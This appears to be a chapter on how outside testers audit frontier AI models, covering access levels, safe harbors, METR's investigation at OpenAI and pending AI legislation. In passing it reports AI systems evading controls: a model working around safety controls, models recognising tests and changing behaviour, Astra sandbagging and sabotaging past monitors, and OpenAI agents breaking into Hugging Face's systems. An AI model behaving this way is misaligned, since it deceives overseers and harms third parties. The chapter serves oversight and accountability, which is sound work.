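People can list most of the weapons that a tester might carry through a scanner, but nobody can list every dangerous thing an AI model might do. A model can respond to any request in any language, use other software and combine harmless steps into a harmful whole. Testers look for the dangers they have thought of, so they may miss others.

Under the 3 ÷ n rule, if a model completed 54,000 test tasks without a serious violation, a tester could say with 95% confidence that its violation rate was below about one in 18,000, but only for tasks like those in the test. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 programming tasks from OpenAI employees and found about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. This is good evidence about programming at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about a hospital or a bank,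 where the model would have different tools and face different situations that could lead it to misbehave.

Rare failures also add up faster in AI models than in security screening at a school entrance. In its monitoring, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. At a rate just below that limit, 100 million outputs would include nearly 10,000 such cases.

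Tests of ability can also be too easy to measure a model's limits. A scanner can't detect more than 100% of weapons, but a model that solves the hardest available tasks may be capable of much more. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It based its conclusions partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. Unlike a scanner, a model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested.

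The comparison with scanners works much better for the safeguards around a model. Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests have a threshold, as a scanner does, and the company set it cautiously for Fable 5.1, accepting that the filters would block some harmless requests. OpenAI tested its monitoring software by instructing Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, or to sabotage certain tasks, and checking whether the monitors detected it. Astra could do badly without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Because OpenAI had given the instructions, it knew what the monitors missed, which schools with scanners almost never know. However, a model that follows an order to cheat may not behave like one that cheats unprompted.

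## What access outside testers of AI models need

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, but with that access alone they can't tell whether the model itself or a separate filter refused a request, what the training data contained, or how the model behaves when the developer's own staff use it. Only the developer can provide this information, so its terms of access limit what outside testers can find.

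### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, using terms from software testing. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. One with white-box access can also study and alter the model, and gray-box access falls in between. The paper added "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system.

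The table splits these levels into items that a developer can grant separately.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product as customers use it, with its filters on | Failures that an ordinary user or attacker could cause |
| Version without safeguards | A "helpful-only" model that seldom refuses, with the filters off | How much help a criminal could get after defeating the safeguards |
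| Visible reasoning | The full text the model generates before it answers | The model's stated reasons, and signs that it recognized a test |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further on chosen examples | Abilities that prompts alone don't bring out |
| Weights | The numbers set during training, and the calculations they produce | Causes of a behavior inside the model, and rare failures that trial and error would miss |
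| Records and staff | Training data, logs, code, internal test results and interviews | Test questions in the training data, and the evidence behind the developer's conclusions |

A tester who has only the public interface can't test the model separately from its filters. Suppose two products get the same score because each gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts. The first product has no filter, but its model refuses almost every attempt. The second product's model always complies, but a filter blocks 99.9% of its answers. If an attacker finds a way around the filter, the first product still gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts, while the second gives it every time.

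Fine-tuning matters most for models that anyone can download, because criminals can retrain those too, but it is also relevant to models that thieves might steal. A tester who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a forbidden answer, while a tester with only an account has to guess. Casper and colleagues think attacks that use the weights are more efficient, and more reliable for finding unusual failures.

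Testers need records as well as the model's weights. In the paper's comparison of methods, a tester with the weights but no outside-the-box access can't evaluate the training data. That tester might never learn that the model had already seen the test questions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, where testers see only a model's answers, as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that this access carries fewer risks than stronger forms, works on any model, and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. Those results have become less reliable now that models sometimes recognize a test and change their behavior, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.2, because testers with only black-box access are unlikely to notice the change.

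### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote, developers did most of the testing of private models themselves. As far as the public knew, outside testers had received black-box access and a few documents, such as model cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a longer list of what outsiders have had:

- testing through a programming interface
- some non-public documents
- the model's reasoning
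- helpful-only versions
- one staff interview
- private assurances from companies about specific claims

The list doesn't include weights or fine-tuning, and a company's private assurance is unverified. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that testers still often get days rather than weeks, although some recent tests have allowed more time, and that they often get information they can't verify. It proposes three standard levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information.

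Access labels such as "gray-box" have become unreliable because papers use them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts visible reasoning as gray-box access, while *Expanding External Access* mentions that black-box testers sometimes receive it. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* puts custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. Readers therefore learn little from a system card that reports "gray-box testing." The card should list what access the testers received, for how long, and what they asked for but didn't get.

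### Protection for uninvited testers

Many people who look for flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards may be breaking the terms of service, and the developer could close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. Closing accounts is a way to keep a product from critics, though it doesn't work as easily for an AI developer as restricting access did for Flock.

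*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow established practices for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close their accounts for the research. Most importantly, the company must not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgment for themselves.

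*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a standard form for outside researchers to report flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared channel for sending reports to every company a flaw might affect. The channel matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's.

A safe harbor makes it harder for a developer to punish researchers for unwelcome results, but protected researchers still see only what a customer sees. Developers also have trouble telling researchers from criminals, since a researcher asking a model for a weapon recipe looks much like a criminal doing the same. Having researchers register with an outside body before testing would help, and the developer would not control who qualified.

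### Testing arrangements in 2025 and 2026

The terms of outside testing vary a great deal, even for a single tester. METR doesn't take payment from developers for these assessments, but developers have had very different powers over its reports.

| METR's work | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Risk report on four developers, May 2026 | The companies saw a draft but could not block the report |
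| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit a summary before METR approved it |

The May report covered AI agents that developers were using internally. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's work, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) says the companies received a draft about a week before publication. They approved the material they had contributed but had no right to approve the final report. This arrangement protects company secrets without letting the companies decide the conclusions. It also covers models that customers can't use yet, which tests timed to a release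 would miss.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions. Early access gave Anthropic time to act, but it also meant that Apollo tested a version that customers never used. A second, shorter test of the final version would show whether the fix worked.

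Government testers have obtained some of the deepest access to safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had tested its protections against biological misuse using helpful-only models and unreleased versions of the safeguards. It also said that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent product, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. These testers don't depend on fees from developers, but the public learned of their work from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing a successful partnership.

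### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' access in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in late July. OpenAI invited them back for two more days to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data. The investigators then pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them for another two days with a broader set. In the end they received about 1,300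 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened the report, which suggests it would have been worse if access had been limited to a single visit.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Nearly all the material dated from July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the questions the agreement excluded: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. METR could report what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. On August 26, METR and Redwood published 91 pages and OpenAI published a 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging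 Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

METR took no fee but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. That is about 20 times what NCS4 reportedly charged Evolv, but METR disclosed the access and used it for the analysis, not as income.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased others and stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR responded by correcting errors and changing some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

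METR depends on good relationships with developers. In a footnote to its report, it acknowledges that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Unlike the auditors in Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat, who needed fees, METR needs invitations, so refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest.

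METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

### Terms for a testing contract

A contract can prevent several of the failures seen in security screening and in developers' reports on their own models.

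| Term | Failure it would prevent | What the contract would require |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed before testing | Evolv drafted the requirements for its own test | The tester chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the passing level, and files them with a third party |
| A named version | Meta advertised a rating earned by a model that developers could not download | The developer identifies the exact model and setup, and reports any later change |
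| Samples drawn by the tester | Edgeworth audited data that SoundThinking had supplied | The tester picks records at random from complete logs |
| No vendor edits to findings | Evolv marked up NCS4's white paper | The developer may point out errors and request redactions on listed grounds, and the report describes its requests |
| Payment disclosed or pooled | The white paper did not mention Evolv's fee | The report states all fees, free services and other dealings, or a common fund pays |
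| Results by category | An average score hid the scanner's trouble with knives | Each type of danger has its own result, with the number of attempts |
| A dated public summary | The Home Office held back findings of bias for more than a year and a half | The tester publishes the main results by a set date, even if the details stay secret |

Random samples let a tester draw conclusions about records nobody has read. If 300 randomly chosen transcripts contain no serious misbehavior, the tester can be 95% confident, by the 3 ÷ n rule, that fewer than about 1% of all transcripts contain any. If the developer picks the 300, the tester can't reliably infer anything about the rest.

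Results for each category should include both error rates, measured at the same setting. For a filter, these are the share of dangerous requests it let through and the share of harmless requests it blocked.

A public summary of a biology test could give the success rate, the number of attempts and any problem the developer has not fixed, but leave out the prompts and answers. If even the success rate would help an attacker, the tester should send the full report to a regulator who can act on it, so that it doesn't go unread like the key finding in the 2025 airport report.

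Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI had the final say on redacting non-public information, but METR could say publicly if something important was missing. That is useful, but an arbitrator with clearance to read the full report would be a better way to settle disputes over redaction. A tester that hopes to test a developer's next model is also unlikely to sue the developer for breaking a contract, which is a reason to write the main terms into law.

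### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues propose what they call de facto white-box access, in which testers run their own programs on the model but can't copy it. They also suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises and legal agreements like those other industries use for audits. METR's visits to OpenAI show that on-site work is practical. These measures don't fully address the risk from helpful-only models, which someone could misuse without copying them. Only a few vetted testers should have access to those models, and the developer should log their use.

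Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable ground for withholding details. In its investigation, METR withheld some numbers and quotations at OpenAI's request and still published its main conclusions. But a company can also call an embarrassing result a trade secret, so a contract should list the kinds of information that qualify, such as training methods and customer data, and exclude test results.

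A tester who has found a problem from the outside will usually need inside access to find its cause. Some companies have nonetheless denied that testers need inside access at all. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system than reading its source code. Source code alone does reveal little about a model whose behavior comes from training, and a good black-box test at least measures what the system does, but testers can use more than one method.

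Delaying a release for outside testing is expensive for a developer whose competitors release new models every few months. Testers can shorten the delay by starting on a late version while the developer runs its own tests, then repeating the most important trials on the final version. Regular assessments of the whole company, like METR's in early 2026, don't have to delay any release. Some delay is still unavoidable, and a developer that gives testers three days shouldn't describe the testing as thorough.

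Developers can also fairly ask whether the testers are good enough at elicitation and analysis. The transcripts at OpenAI were so long that even METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. A licensing body could measure applicants' competence directly by giving them a model with a planted flaw and recording who finds it.

### Europe's code and the American bills

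The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Meta declined to sign it that month. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, as industrial plants in Gujarat originally chose their own auditors, so much of the same conflict of interest remains.

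The code is stronger on access after release. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's reasoning. They may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which helps keep test questions hidden, as NIST does with its photographs. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, which puts a version of the safe harbor into practice. They normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

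Three AI proposals were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws such as California's SB 53.

| | EU code | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
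|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators appointed by the developer | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Standard for the model | The developer defines acceptable risk | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license verification organizations and set minimum standards for their technical skill and independence. Each very large developer would have to retain a licensed organization of its choice, according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Washington think tank FAI. Very large developers were companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*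 (2026), from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Trahan, gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting a month could therefore cost about $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53. The July version would also have overridden SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but the revised bill dropped that approach.

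Licensing removes incompetent testers, and it could remove dishonest ones if Commerce repeated some of their work. But a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed organization. Having Commerce assign the organization and collect the fee would be a small change that would help a great deal.

The SAFE AI Act has the best answer to the conflict of interest. Government evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally and again before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents this as the end of companies policing themselves. But the airport tests show that governments can withhold results too, so the bill needs a fixed date for public summaries. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

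Some form of inside access now has fairly wide support. Sen. Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding evaluators in the laboratories (FAS, 2026, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI and organizations including Consumer Reports asked for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

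Anthropic's draft bill is weaker on independence. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. Anthropic calls these sensible policies. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. The payment rule is also weak because a developer could pay the same fee whatever the evaluator finds, yet base the next contract on the findings.

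Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract that day, before the auditor had examined any models.
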